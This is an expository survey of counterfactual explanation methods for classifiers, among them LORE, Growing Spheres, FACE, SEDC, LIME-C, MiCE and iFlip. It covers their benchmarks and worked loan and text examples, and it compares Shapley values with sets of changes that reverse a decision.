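Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whose loan application fails. The decision tree refuses clerks aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900. Four other branches of the tree end in a loan.

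| Branch that grants the loan | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|
| Aged 25 or under, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Aged over 17 and up to 25, other job | 1 |
| Aged over 25, other job, income up to 1,500 | 2 |
| Aged over 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE keeps the first two. To turn a rule into a counterfactual row, it changes each value that fails a condition just enough to meet it, so the applicant needs either an income just over 900 or another job. Age is part of the rule for the refusal, but changing it alone would not help, because the tree also refuses a 26-year-old clerk with an income of 800.

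Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on census data about income, on German credit records and on data from COMPAS, a system that scores the risk that US defendants will reoffend. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. LORE's tree agreed with the black box on the instance being explained in 96% of cases. It matched the black box's prediction more often than LIME did in six of the nine pairings of dataset and black box.

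The counterfactual rules were much less reliable. Only 59% of the rows that LORE built from them flipped the black box's prediction. The genetic algorithm helped, since the figure fell to 49% with randomly generated rows in its place and to 35% with the 100 nearest real rows.

One likely reason is that LORE places each suggested row right at the edge of a branch, where a small error in the tree matters most. A tree usually splits on one column at a time, so it can only approximate a slanted boundary with steps. In the two-feature model, lowering $x_1$ alone flips the output only below 0.889. If the tree put its split at 0.92, LORE would suggest (0.92, 1), which scores 0.514 and does not flip the output. Querying the model once more for each suggestion would catch such failures. LORE also already has hundreds of rows that flip the prediction, and could show the closest of them alongside the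 rules.

### What counts as near in a table

Both methods need a distance measure, and Amgoud and Cooper observe that counterfactual methods differ mainly in how they define closeness. Closeness is harder to define for tables than for images because a table's columns have different units and types.

Growing Spheres assumes the user has scaled all features to the same range. Without scaling, a ball with a radius of 1,000 would include every age but only a narrow band of incomes. Users often rescale each column to run from 0 to 1, but a single extreme value can then squeeze the rest into a small part of that range. If the highest earner in the data makes £5 million, a rise from £30,000 to £45,000 is a change of about 0.003. The median-based scaling of Wachter and colleagues largely avoids this. Guidotti and colleagues tried three distances in LORE on the credit records and found little difference,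 which they attribute to the tree smoothing over the details. Their comparison didn't include the share of counterfactual rows that flipped the prediction.

Categorical columns have no natural scale. LORE gives them a weight equal to their share of the columns:

$$d(x,z)=\frac{h}{m}\,d_{\text{cat}}(x,z)+\frac{m-h}{m}\,d_{\text{num}}(x,z)$$

Here $h$ of the $m$ columns are categorical, $d_{\text{cat}}$ is the share of categorical columns that differ, and $d_{\text{num}}$ is a normalised distance over the numerical columns. One of the loan applicant's three columns is categorical, so any change of job adds 1/3 to the distance. A rise in income from 800 to 901 would normally add far less. But LORE counts each change as one failed condition when it picks its rules, so the genetic search and the choice of rules measure the size of a change differently.

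*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 11 counterfactual methods, used a version of Growing Spheres that picks 0 or 1 at random for columns with two values. Several of the methods couldn't handle more than two categories, so the benchmark kept the most common value of each categorical column and merged the rest, which turned countries into "US" and "Non-US". Categorical columns also complicate evaluation. *FlowCF* (2026) counts changes to categorical and numerical columns separately but measures distance only over the numerical ones, so a method can appear to find closer counterfactuals by changing categories instead of numbers.

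Some columns cannot change, and others, such as age, can change in only one direction. Growing Spheres can leave fixed columns out of the search, but the nearest flip may then be much farther away. With $x_1$ fixed in the two-feature model, $x_2$ has to fall below 0.5, and the distance grows from 0.108 to just over 0.5.

Whether to hold a column fixed depends on what the explanation is for. In one of LORE's examples from the COMPAS data, the prediction for an African-American defendant is "high risk", and one of the counterfactual rules changes the defendant's race to Native American. This is useless as advice, but someone checking for discrimination would want to see it, and a search with race held fixed would not have found it.

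Columns may also change together, as income and job tenure do in an example from Pawelczyk and colleagues. A method that treats them as independent underestimates the effort involved, and the accompanying change may itself affect the prediction. Some methods therefore search in the compressed code of an autoencoder, where one small step changes related columns together. But the decoder is imprecise and tends to alter many other columns slightly. On the census data with a neural network, one such method, REVISE, made 8.65 unnecessary changes per row, compared with 3.77 for Growing Spheres.

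### Flips that no training data supports

Even with a sensible distance measure, the nearest counterfactual may be in a region where the classifier had no training data. A random forest, for example, may predict a class in a small pocket that contains no training rows of that class. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) raised this objection against their own method, Growing Spheres, and others in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They argue that a doctor should not have to rely on a counterfactual that has no connection to any existing medical case.

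A counterfactual is called justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training row of the same predicted class without crossing the decision boundary. Queries can't check every point on a path, so in practice the test is whether a chain of sampled points links the two, each within a small distance of the next and all with the same prediction.

Their first test looks for unjustified flips around an instance. It finds the nearest correctly classified training row of another class and draws random samples from a ball around the instance that extends to that row. It then links neighbouring samples that share that row's class. Any group that isn't linked to the training row is suspect, so the test extends the sampling to more distant training rows, one at a time, until the group connects to one or stops growing.

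The second test checks whether the counterfactual that a method returns for an instance is justified. It covers only high-risk instances, where at least a quarter of the flipped samples nearby were unjustified.

| Data and classifier | Instances with an unjustified flip nearby | Growing Spheres: justified, high-risk instances | LORE: justified, high-risk instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63% | 70% |
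| Two interlocking half-moons, random forest | 37% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 93% | 100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 94% | 98% |

On the recidivism data, unjustified flips nearby seldom led either method to return an unjustified counterfactual, despite the worrying figures in the first column. For high-risk instances, where at least 25% of the flipped samples around them were unjustified, only 6% of Growing Spheres' counterfactuals were. On the two simplest datasets, however, about a third of its counterfactuals were unjustified. LORE, which returned rows instead of rules for this test, did at least as well on every dataset. Laugel and colleagues suggest this is because LORE minimises the number of changed features and so may move farther from the instance, past the small pockets.

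Justification is also a weaker requirement than plausibility. The two-feature model has one straight boundary, so all flips are connected to one another, and all are justified if the model correctly classifies at least one training row on their side. If the two features are equal in every real row, (0.88, 1) is still justified, even though no such row could occur.

How much the objection matters depends on what the counterfactual is used for. An unjustified counterfactual still describes the classifier correctly and may expose a fault in it, but it is a poor basis for advice because the classifier's prediction at that point may be wrong. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, point out that a loan applicant who follows such advice may get the loan and then default.

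### What plausibility costs

One reply is to sample where the data are, as MeLIME does. FACE goes further and returns a real row, along with a route to it through other real rows. It links rows that are close together and gives a link more weight if it passes through a region with little data. The user can remove impossible links, such as those that lower someone's age, and set a minimum confidence for the final prediction. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight to a row with the desired outcome. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE only on artificial data and handwritten digits, but the CARLA benchmark later included it. The table gives CARLA's results for a neural network on the census data, where the desired prediction was a high income.

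| | Growing Spheres | FACE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the five nearest real rows with the desired prediction | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Unnecessary changes per row | 3.77 | 5.19 | 0.53 |
| Changes to age, sex or race per row | 0.09 | 1.45 | 0.17 |
| Seconds per row | 0.01 | 4.36 | 0.13 |

FACE's counterfactuals had more support in the data than those from Growing Spheres, but they made more unnecessary changes and often altered columns that should have stayed fixed. DiCE did better than FACE on all four measures without using a model of the data. However, the measure of support is rough because it ignores how far away the five nearest rows are, so a row far from all the data could get a perfect score.

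In an exact search, a plausibility requirement can never bring the nearest flip closer, because it only removes candidates. In the small model, requiring the two features to be equal increases the distance to the nearest flip from 0.108 to 0.129. But practical methods rarely find the exact minimum, so a method that takes the data into account may still find a closer flip than one that ignores them. In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), FACE scored better than DiCE on plausibility and similarity to the instance across several datasets, including bank records and credit data from the scoring company FICO.

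The 2026 benchmarks are similarly mixed. In the comparison by Furman and colleagues, which doesn't include Growing Spheres or LORE, PPCEF and CCHVAE produced highly plausible rows and stayed closer to the instance than any other method except CADEX. Both first learn a model of the data, PPCEF with a normalizing flow and CCHVAE with an autoencoder. SACE, which works from known cases, stayed closest to the data overall but moved much farther from the instance.

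*PAR* (2026), which covers the census data and two credit datasets, reports that more plausible counterfactuals were often farther from the original row. Its results for the different methods aren't fully comparable, because PAR works on binned columns and the other methods on raw values, each with its own classifier and measure of plausibility.

Minimality has its own drawback, because a small change can easily return a row just across the boundary to its original class. Ignatiev and colleagues checked which columns of each counterfactual could take any value without undoing the flip. For neural networks, 38% of Growing Spheres' counterfactuals had no such column, so changing any single column could undo the flip. The figure was 12% for counterfactuals that were built from the irreducible sets and then moved farther from the boundary without changing more columns.

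## LIME-C and MiCE: using importance scores to choose what to change

Growing Spheres and LORE change columns more or less at random, which works for a table with a few dozen columns. A document classifier usually has a column for every word in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and even a short text contains too many combinations of words to test them all. Ranking the words by importance and changing the highest-ranked ones first can narrow the search. This also tests the ranking, because a poor one should lead to failed or needlessly large changes.

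### SEDC: a search for words to delete

The benchmark for these methods is an older search that doesn't rank the words in advance. In 2014, Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, studied classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with adult content, hate speech or violence. When a classifier blocks a page, someone may have to explain the decision to a customer. Scoring every word would show which words had the most influence, but Martens and Provost objected that it would not show which combination of words produced the classification. They instead defined an explanation as a set of words $E$ from the document $D$ for which

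$$C(D\setminus E)\neq C(D)\quad\text{and}\quad C(D\setminus E')=C(D)\ \text{ for every smaller set } E'\subset E$$

where $C$ is the classifier and $D\setminus E$ is the document without those words. Such a set is irreducible, since deleting only part of it is not enough. For one page that the classifier labelled as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" seems out of place, but adult sites often open with a message that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

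Because the definition covers only deletions, it can explain why a page was classified as adult but not why another page wasn't, since that explanation would involve words the page lacks.

Martens and Provost proposed SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification) to find such sets. It is a best-first search, so it always continues from the most promising set so far. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) uses the following version.

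1. Delete each word on its own and query the classifier. If any deletion changes the class, return the one that changes the score most.
2. Otherwise, take the set whose deletion has lowered the score most so far. Form every set that adds one more word to it, and query the classifier on each.
3. If any of these sets changes the class, return the one that changes the score most. If none does, go back to step 2 with the best set that the search has not yet extended. This may be an older, smaller set, so the search can back out of a poor choice.
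4. Give up after 50 rounds, or when the sets would exceed 30 words.

Suppose a simple classifier gives a page 4 points for "adult", 3 for "enter", 2 for "fiction" and 1 for "welcome", and flags it at 5 points or more. A page with all four words has 10 points. No single deletion changes the class, since even deleting "adult" leaves 6 points. SEDC then tests deleting "adult" together with each of the other words. Deleting "adult" and "enter" leaves 3 points, and deleting "adult" and "fiction" leaves 4. Both pairs change the class, and SEDC returns "adult" and "enter" because deleting them lowers the score further.

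But "enter", "fiction" and "welcome" also form an irreducible set. Deleting all three leaves 4 points, and deleting any two leaves at least 5. This set is larger than the one SEDC returns, and it doesn't include the most important word.

SEDC always finds a set of the smallest possible size with a linear classifier like this one, but with other classifiers it may include words that aren't needed to flip the prediction. For example, it can start with one word, add a second and then a third, and never test whether the last two would have been enough.

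Testing every combination would avoid this, but it soon takes too long. Ramon and colleagues tried it on a person whose film-viewing history had led a classifier to predict "male". The person had watched 34 films, and the smallest set that changed the prediction contained six of them. Finding that set took 117 minutes and meant checking up to 1.7 million combinations. For someone who had watched 151 films, the program ran out of memory after testing the sets of four.

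### LIME-C and SHAP-C: deleting features in order of importance

Ramon and colleagues proposed two alternatives that start from importance scores. LIME-C runs LIME with 5,000 perturbed samples, without the usual cap on the number of features, and sorts the features by their coefficients. It then deletes the top feature and queries the model, deletes the top two and queries again, and so on until the prediction flips or it has deleted 30 features. SHAP-C does the same with SHAP scores, using a row of zeros as the background. After ranking the features, each method needs at most 30 more queries.

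They compared both with SEDC on 13 datasets, three of texts and ten of behaviour, such as the films people had watched or the Facebook pages they had liked. They trained a linear and a nonlinear model on each dataset. With the linear models, all three methods flipped more than 97% of the predictions on average. The nonlinear models' predictions were harder to flip, as the success rates for five of the datasets show.

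| Nonlinear model trained on | Average features per instance | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr photos | 3 | 28.7% | 28.3% | 28.7% |
| Fraud records | 14 | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Facebook likes | 85 | 70.3% | 92.7% | 89.7% |
| Film viewing (larger dataset) | 153 | 88.3% | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Online dating | 227 | 77.0% | 81.7% | 72.3% |
| Average of all 13 datasets | | 88.5% | 91.8% | 89.3% |

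SEDC's failures come from its early rounds. In some nonlinear models, deleting any single feature leaves the score unchanged, so SEDC has to pick one at random and can use up its 50 rounds on poor choices. This would happen with a classifier that flags any page containing at least one of three words, if the page contains all three. LIME probably works better here because its samples lack many features at once, and some will lack all three words.

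SHAP-C had a different problem with the fraud data. For instances with more than 12 features, every SHAP score was zero, so the scores could not be used to rank the features. Increasing the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000 raised the success rate to as much as 100%.

On the Flickr data, all three methods failed on about 70% of instances, even though most instances had only a few features to delete. This is likely because the model predicted the same class for an empty row, so no deletion could flip the prediction.

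Ramon and colleagues compared the sizes of the counterfactuals on the instances that all the methods could explain. With linear models, the three methods had the same median size on every dataset, between one and three features. With nonlinear models, no method always gave the smallest counterfactuals. On the Facebook data, SEDC deleted 8.3 features on average, LIME-C 3.6 and SHAP-C 4.1. On the dating data, SEDC's median was 2 features, compared with about 4 for LIME-C and 5 for SHAP-C.

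LIME-C has to delete features in ranked order, so if the first and fourth would be enough together, it still deletes the second and third. Even so, the rankings were far better than chance. A search that picked features at random, keeping only deletions that lowered the score, needed a median of 9 features on the Facebook data and 19 on the dating data.

SEDC was usually the fastest, with a median time below 0.4 seconds on every dataset. If it finds a set of three features without backtracking in an instance with 100, it needs only 297 queries, while LIME-C always starts with 5,000. But on instances that needed many deletions, SEDC took up to 212 seconds, while the other two never took more than 9. Ramon and colleagues concluded that LIME-C was the best alternative to SEDC because its speed and success rate were more consistent. They suggested using the LIME ranking only to decide what to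 try first, and then continuing to look for smaller sets.

### MiCE: rewriting words

Deleting a film from someone's viewing history leaves a history that another person could have, but deleting words from a sentence often leaves something nobody would write. Deletion also can't show what would happen if the sentence contained different words. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) presents a method, MiCE, that instead replaces words using T5, a language model that can fill in gaps in a text.

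First they train T5 to be an editor for the classifier in question. They score each token (a word or part of a word) in a training text by its gradient:

$$s_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert_1$$

Here $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ inside the classifier, and $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's score for label $y$. A high value means that a slight change in those numbers would change the score a lot. Ross and colleagues mask between 20% and 55% of the tokens, starting with those that have the highest values, and put the label at the front of the text. T5 learns to predict the masked tokens from the label and the remaining text. When the label is "negative", it learns to fill the gaps with words typical of negative reviews.

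MiCE then edits the instance as follows.

1. Choose a target label, by default the classifier's second most probable one, and write it at the front of the text.
2. Mask some percentage of the tokens, again guided by the gradients. Have T5 fill in the gaps 15 times, and query the classifier on each version.
3. Adjust the percentage by binary search between 0% and 55%. If masking 27.5% produces a flip, for instance, try about 14% next, and if it doesn't, try about 41%. Four tries narrow the percentage down to a range of about 3.4 points.
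4. If no version flips the prediction, keep the three with the highest probability of the target label and edit them again, for up to three rounds. Keeping several candidates in this way is called beam search.

MiCE needs access to the classifier's gradients, so it cannot explain a pure black box. It is also slow, taking about 15 seconds for an average film review.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews from IMDB, newsgroup posts with six possible topics, and RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages. The table gives the flip rate, then the average share of words changed. This share is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the length of the original.

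| Version of MiCE | Film reviews | Newsgroup topics | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking, labels predicted by the classifier | 100%, 17.3% | 99.2%, 26.1% | 91.5%, 33.1% |
| Gradient masking, true labels | 100%, 18.5% | 99.2%, 27.1% | 94.5%, 33.5% |
| Random masking, labels predicted by the classifier | 100%, 25.7% | 96.8%, 37.8% | 79.9%, 44.0% |
| T5 without the extra training | 99.5%, 36.0% | 94.1%, 41.8% | not tested |

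Some of MiCE's edits revealed specific faults in the models. In one positive review, MiCE changed the closing rating from "7/10" to "4/10", and the classifier switched to negative although the rest of the review was still full of praise. In a reading question, a passenger in a small plane jokingly thanks the pilot for "two trips", meaning his first and his last. The model answered that he had flown twice. When MiCE removed the joke, the model correctly answered "only once".

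To check whether the rating was an isolated case, Ross and colleagues took the 902 edits that changed no more than 5% of a review and compared how often MiCE removed each token with how common that token was in the reviews. MiCE disproportionately removed tokens such as "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" when the target was negative, and tokens such as "4/10" when it was positive. This is good evidence that the classifier relies on ratings, but it doesn't show how many predictions depend on them, because the count covers only the smallest edits. Changing only the rating in every review that has one would measure that.

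### How much the importance scores help

The random-masking row of the table shows what the gradients contribute. Ross and colleagues describe this variant as masking random tokens while training the editor. On the film reviews, it raised the share of words changed from 17.3% to 25.7%, although every prediction still flipped. On the reading questions, it also lowered the flip rate from 91.5% to 79.9%. Importance scores therefore help MiCE find smaller edits and, on the hardest task, flip more predictions.

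The target label mattered even more. With gradient masking but no label in either stage, MiCE changed 36.9% of the words in a film review. This fell to 32.7% when T5 received the label only during training, and to 36.2% when it received the label only during editing. T5 had to learn what the labels meant during training and then receive the right one during editing.

Words below the top of the ranking can matter too. In the earlier example with points, deleting "enter", "fiction" and "welcome" changed the class without touching "adult", the most important word. MiCE's edits to film reviews suggest that predictions for real texts can also be flipped in several ways. Ross and colleagues looked at 76 reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment, all of which flipped the classifier's prediction. On average, people changed 14.9% of the words and MiCE changed 17.9%, but MiCE changed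 only 30% of the tokens that people had changed.

Some of the words changed in a MiCE edit may also be unnecessary. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might be enough to flip the prediction, so their edits don't meet the standard that Martens and Provost set for deletions. Masking a fixed percentage of the text makes this likely, because T5 may rewrite several words when the classifier is sensitive to only one of them.

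*TIGTEC* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2023), a later method, avoids much of this by replacing one token at a time, starting with the most important. A language model suggests substitutes, and the method keeps the versions that best combine a high probability of the target label with a meaning close to the original. On 1,000 short film reviews, TIGTEC flipped 98.2% of predictions and changed 4.2% of the words, while MiCE flipped 99.6% and changed 18.0%. Bhan and colleagues also compared importance rankings with random choice. Choosing tokens at random changed 9.4% of the words, compared with 4.4% when they were ranked by SHAP and 4.2% when they were ranked by the classifier's attention weights. Success rates differed less, at 92.0% for random choice and about 96% for the other two. The figures for this second comparison are rough, because they come from trial runs of only 20 texts each,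 in which other settings also varied.

### iFlip: revising an edit until the prediction flips

Newer methods leave the whole edit to a large language model. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) introduced one called iFlip. It prompts the language model to change a text's label with as few edits as possible, then runs a separate classifier on the result. If the classifier doesn't predict the target label, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times.

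Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback: the classifier's confidence in its current prediction; a list of the most important words according to SHAP, LIME or one of two other methods; and criticism written by the language model itself. They also tried combining confidence, SHAP and written criticism.

The iFlip experiments used film reviews, news topics and pairs of sentences. For the pairs, the classifier predicts whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. On average, iFlip's flip rate was 78.8% higher in relative terms than the rates of three earlier methods based on language models. The edited texts were about 5% less similar in meaning to the originals.

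The gain varied widely between tasks. With Llama 3.3 as the editor and written feedback, iFlip flipped 90.0% of news topics, compared with 41.6% to 63.6% for the earlier methods. Film reviews left little room for improvement because the earlier methods already flipped about 90%. Editing the premise of a sentence pair flipped only 56.6%. The editors were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so a stronger editor might do better.

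Three participants also rated edits of ten news articles. They gave iFlip 5.1 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.9 and 2.7 for two of the earlier methods, but the study is too small to show much.

Some of iFlip's edits may reveal little about the particular classifier. Wang and colleagues tested Llama's edits on a second classifier that wasn't used to produce them. On film reviews, 94.2% of the edits flipped the second classifier's predictions, compared with 99.6% for the original classifier. Most of these edits probably reverse the sentiment for any competent reader. An edit like changing "7/10" to "4/10" is more useful for finding faults, because a person would still call the review positive.

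The importance rankings helped iFlip less than they helped MiCE and TIGTEC. The next table gives flip rates for the smallest editor, OLMo2-7B, under different kinds of feedback. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | Premise edits | Hypothesis edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% | 74.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
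| Top words by LIME | 96.8% | 73.0% | 55.8% | 73.6% | 74.8% |
| Top words by SHAP | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% | 77.9% |
| Written criticism | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| Classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% | 80.9% |

Random words produced more flips on average than the top words from LIME or SHAP, and LIME's top words did no better than no feedback. Wang and colleagues found that using the most important words rather than the least important ones raised the flip rate by about 1% and reduced the amount of editing by 11%. In the MiCE and TIGTEC results on film reviews, importance scores also did more to keep edits small than to make flips possible.

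One explanation Wang and colleagues offer is that the language models didn't stick to the listed words and often rephrased whole sentences. MiCE and TIGTEC avoid this problem by masking the chosen words, which controls where the changes go. The prompts may also have contributed. As Wang and colleagues describe it, iFlip sends back only edits that failed to flip the label, but the prompts they print for the importance and confidence feedback are worded as if the edit had already flipped it and only needed to be smaller.

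Wang and colleagues also tested what happens if the revisions continue after a success. In one example, the premise was "Man in robe making designs on dirt ground" and the hypothesis was "A man making designs in the dirt outside". The classifier predicted that the hypothesis neither followed from the premise nor contradicted it, and the revisions aimed to change that prediction to a contradiction. The first attempt only changed "outside" to "outdoors" and did not change the prediction. The second, "A man is carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors", changed it to a contradiction. The third added that another man was making designs on the ground outside, and the prediction returned to the original label and stayed there for the remaining two rounds.

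Such reversals were common with OLMo2-7B. For premise edits with confidence feedback, the flip rate fell from 66.0% to 34.0% when iFlip didn't stop at the first success. Wang and colleagues conclude that stopping early is essential, but their test discards a successful edit whenever a later revision fails. Saving each success while looking for a smaller edit would avoid lowering the flip rate. The carpet sentence could be much improved, since it shares only "A man" with the original and doesn't show which of the original words the prediction depended on.

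## Loan decisions with the same importance scores and different counterfactuals

LIME-C and TIGTEC work because changing the highest-ranked features often flips a prediction. But a ranking doesn't show how many of those features have to change, or whether changing only one would affect the prediction. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue that even exact importance scores don't provide this information. They support the argument with models small enough to check by hand, and then with real loan data.

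### Sets of inputs that change a decision

The argument starts from the difference between a model's score and the decision based on it. A lender's model may output a 24% risk of default, and the lender may then refuse every applicant whose risk is above a cut-off. The same score can lead to different decisions, since a lender may accept a riskier applicant who pays a higher interest rate. An applicant who asks why they were refused is asking about the decision rather than the score.

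Fernández-Loría and colleagues explain a decision by an irreducible set of features, as SEDC does, but the features can be of any kind, not just words. Replacing the values of all the features in the set, for example with their averages, changes the decision, but replacing only some of them doesn't. They also use SEDC's best-first search, but correct it so that when it finds a set that changes the decision, it tests every subset and keeps the smallest one that still changes it.

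They call such a set a counterfactual explanation, which uses "counterfactual" loosely. The altered row may not be close to the instance, because each changed feature takes its full replacement value even if a smaller change would have been enough.

### Three rules with the same Shapley values

Their examples have three features, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$. Each is 1 in the instance and has a replacement value of 0. The system outputs 1 if its score is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. It may help to think of the features as warning signs in a loan application and of the output 1 as a refusal. Suppose the score is

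$$\hat{Y}=A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3$$

With all three signs present, the score is 22. We find the Shapley values by starting with every feature at 0 and switching the features on in each of the six possible orders. The second column shows the score after each step, and the last row shows the average amount each feature adds.

| Joining order | Score after each step | $A_1$ adds | $A_2$ adds | $A_3$ adds |
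|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 1, 2, 22 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_2$ | 1, 11, 22 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| $A_2, A_1, A_3$ | 1, 2, 22 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| $A_2, A_3, A_1$ | 1, 11, 22 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| $A_3, A_1, A_2$ | 0, 11, 22 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| $A_3, A_2, A_1$ | 0, 11, 22 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | | 6 | 6 | 10 |

$A_3$ has the largest Shapley value but no effect on the decision. If $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, the score is already at least 1, and if both are absent, $A_3$ adds nothing. The only way to reverse the refusal is to remove both $A_1$ and $A_2$.

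An obvious remedy is to compute the Shapley values for the decision instead of the score. $A_3$ then gets 0, as it should. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues compare this system with two others, whose scores are

$$A_1A_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad (A_1+A_2)(1-A_3)+A_1A_2(3A_3-2)$$

Both scores are always 0 or 1, so each equals the decision. The longer score is 1 when only $A_1$ is present, when only $A_2$ is present, and when all three are. Each cell below lists what $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ add to the decision, in that order.

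| Joining order | Refuse if $A_1$ or $A_2$ | Refuse if $A_1$ and $A_2$ | Refuse if only $A_1$, only $A_2$, or all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 1 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_2$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, −1 |
| $A_2, A_1, A_3$ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 1 |
| $A_2, A_3, A_1$ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1 |
| $A_3, A_1, A_2$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| $A_3, A_2, A_1$ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
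| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Changes that reverse the refusal | $A_1$ and $A_2$ together | $A_1$ alone, or $A_2$ alone | any one of the three alone |

The three rules have identical Shapley values, yet an applicant would need different advice under each. Under the "or" rule, removing one warning sign does not reverse the refusal, whereas under the "and" rule, removing either $A_1$ or $A_2$ does. In the last column, $A_3$ has a Shapley value of 0 because its two positive contributions cancel its two negative ones, yet removing it alone reverses the refusal. Removing $A_1$ as well would bring the refusal back.

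The averages are the same because they mix necessity with sufficiency. $A_1$ gets credit under the "or" rule when it joins before $A_2$, because it is sufficient for a refusal, and under the "and" rule when it joins after $A_2$, because it is necessary for one. The effect of changing a single feature of the instance depends only on the orders in which that feature joins last. These make up a third of the orders when there are three features and a twelfth when there are twelve.

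These rules are artificial, but the problem isn't limited to three features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, in yes/no functions of any number of variables, irrelevant features can have higher Shapley values than relevant ones. A feature is irrelevant here if it belongs to none of the irreducible sets that guarantee the prediction when held fixed, so it also belongs to no irreducible set of changes that flips the prediction. In such cases the ranking is wrong, which is worse than a tie that hides a difference. The proof doesn't show how often trained models behave this way.

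### Refused loans at LendingClub

To see whether the same thing happens with real data, Fernández-Loría and colleagues took 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest from LendingClub, where individuals fund other people's loans. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the loans to predict default from twelve features, including the loan amount, income and credit history. A simulated system then refused any applicant with a predicted risk above 23%. They computed SHAP scores for the decision, as in the table of three rules, and used averages as the replacement values.

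The loan amount had the highest SHAP score in all four of the refused applications examined. Loans 1 and 4 also had the same most important features, but their counterfactual sets were much less alike.

| | Loan 1 | Loan 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount, compared with the average | $16,122 more | $12,372 more |
| Annual income, compared with the average | $9,065 less | $15,065 less |
| Sets of changes that reverse the refusal | 6 | 15 |
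| Is changing the loan amount enough? | yes | yes |
| Is changing the income enough? | no | yes |

Changing the loan amount alone was the only counterfactual the two loans shared. For Loan 1, income had to change together with another feature, such as the length of the credit history, which was 92 months below average.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues then considered only the loan amount and income for Loan 4, as features an applicant might be able to change. SHAP gave each a score of 0.5, and changing either one reversed the refusal. When they made the cut-off stricter by lowering it 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed to change both, but the SHAP scores were still 0.5 each. The original refusal had depended on both values together, whereas under the stricter cut-off either value alone was enough for a refusal.

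Ordinary SHAP scores, computed for the risk instead of the decision, would have done better here. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the formula for a linear model when SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones:

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

The importance score of feature $i$ is $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the model's coefficient, $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $\mu_i$ is the average. A logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so $\phi_i$ is exactly how far the log-odds fall when feature $i$ changes to its average. Anyone who also knows the cut-off can add up the importance scores of several features to see whether changing them all to their averages would lower the log-odds enough to reach it.

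Suppose the predicted risk is 24%, the loan amount has a score of 0.15, and income has a score of 0.12. Lowering the risk to 23% requires reducing the log-odds by about 0.06, so either change is enough. Lowering it to 20.5% requires a reduction of about 0.20, so the applicant needs both changes. The loan study is therefore a good argument against computing SHAP on a yes/no decision, but a weaker one against importance scores in general.

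Adding up features' Shapley values gives the effect of removing them together only if the features don't interact. In the example with a score of 22, $A_1$ and $A_2$ have a combined Shapley value of 12, but removing both lowers the score by 22.

Another of their studies used models with interactions. A charity mails donation requests to the 5% of households with the highest expected gift, calculated by multiplying the outputs of two boosted-tree models, one for the chance of a donation and one for the amount. For one selected household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP score in the amount model, yet it was in all six sets of changes that would have taken the household off the list. Fernández-Loría and colleagues see the same cancelling of positive and negative effects here as with $A_3$, although the negative score explains the amount model's output and not the decision.

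### The choice of replacement values

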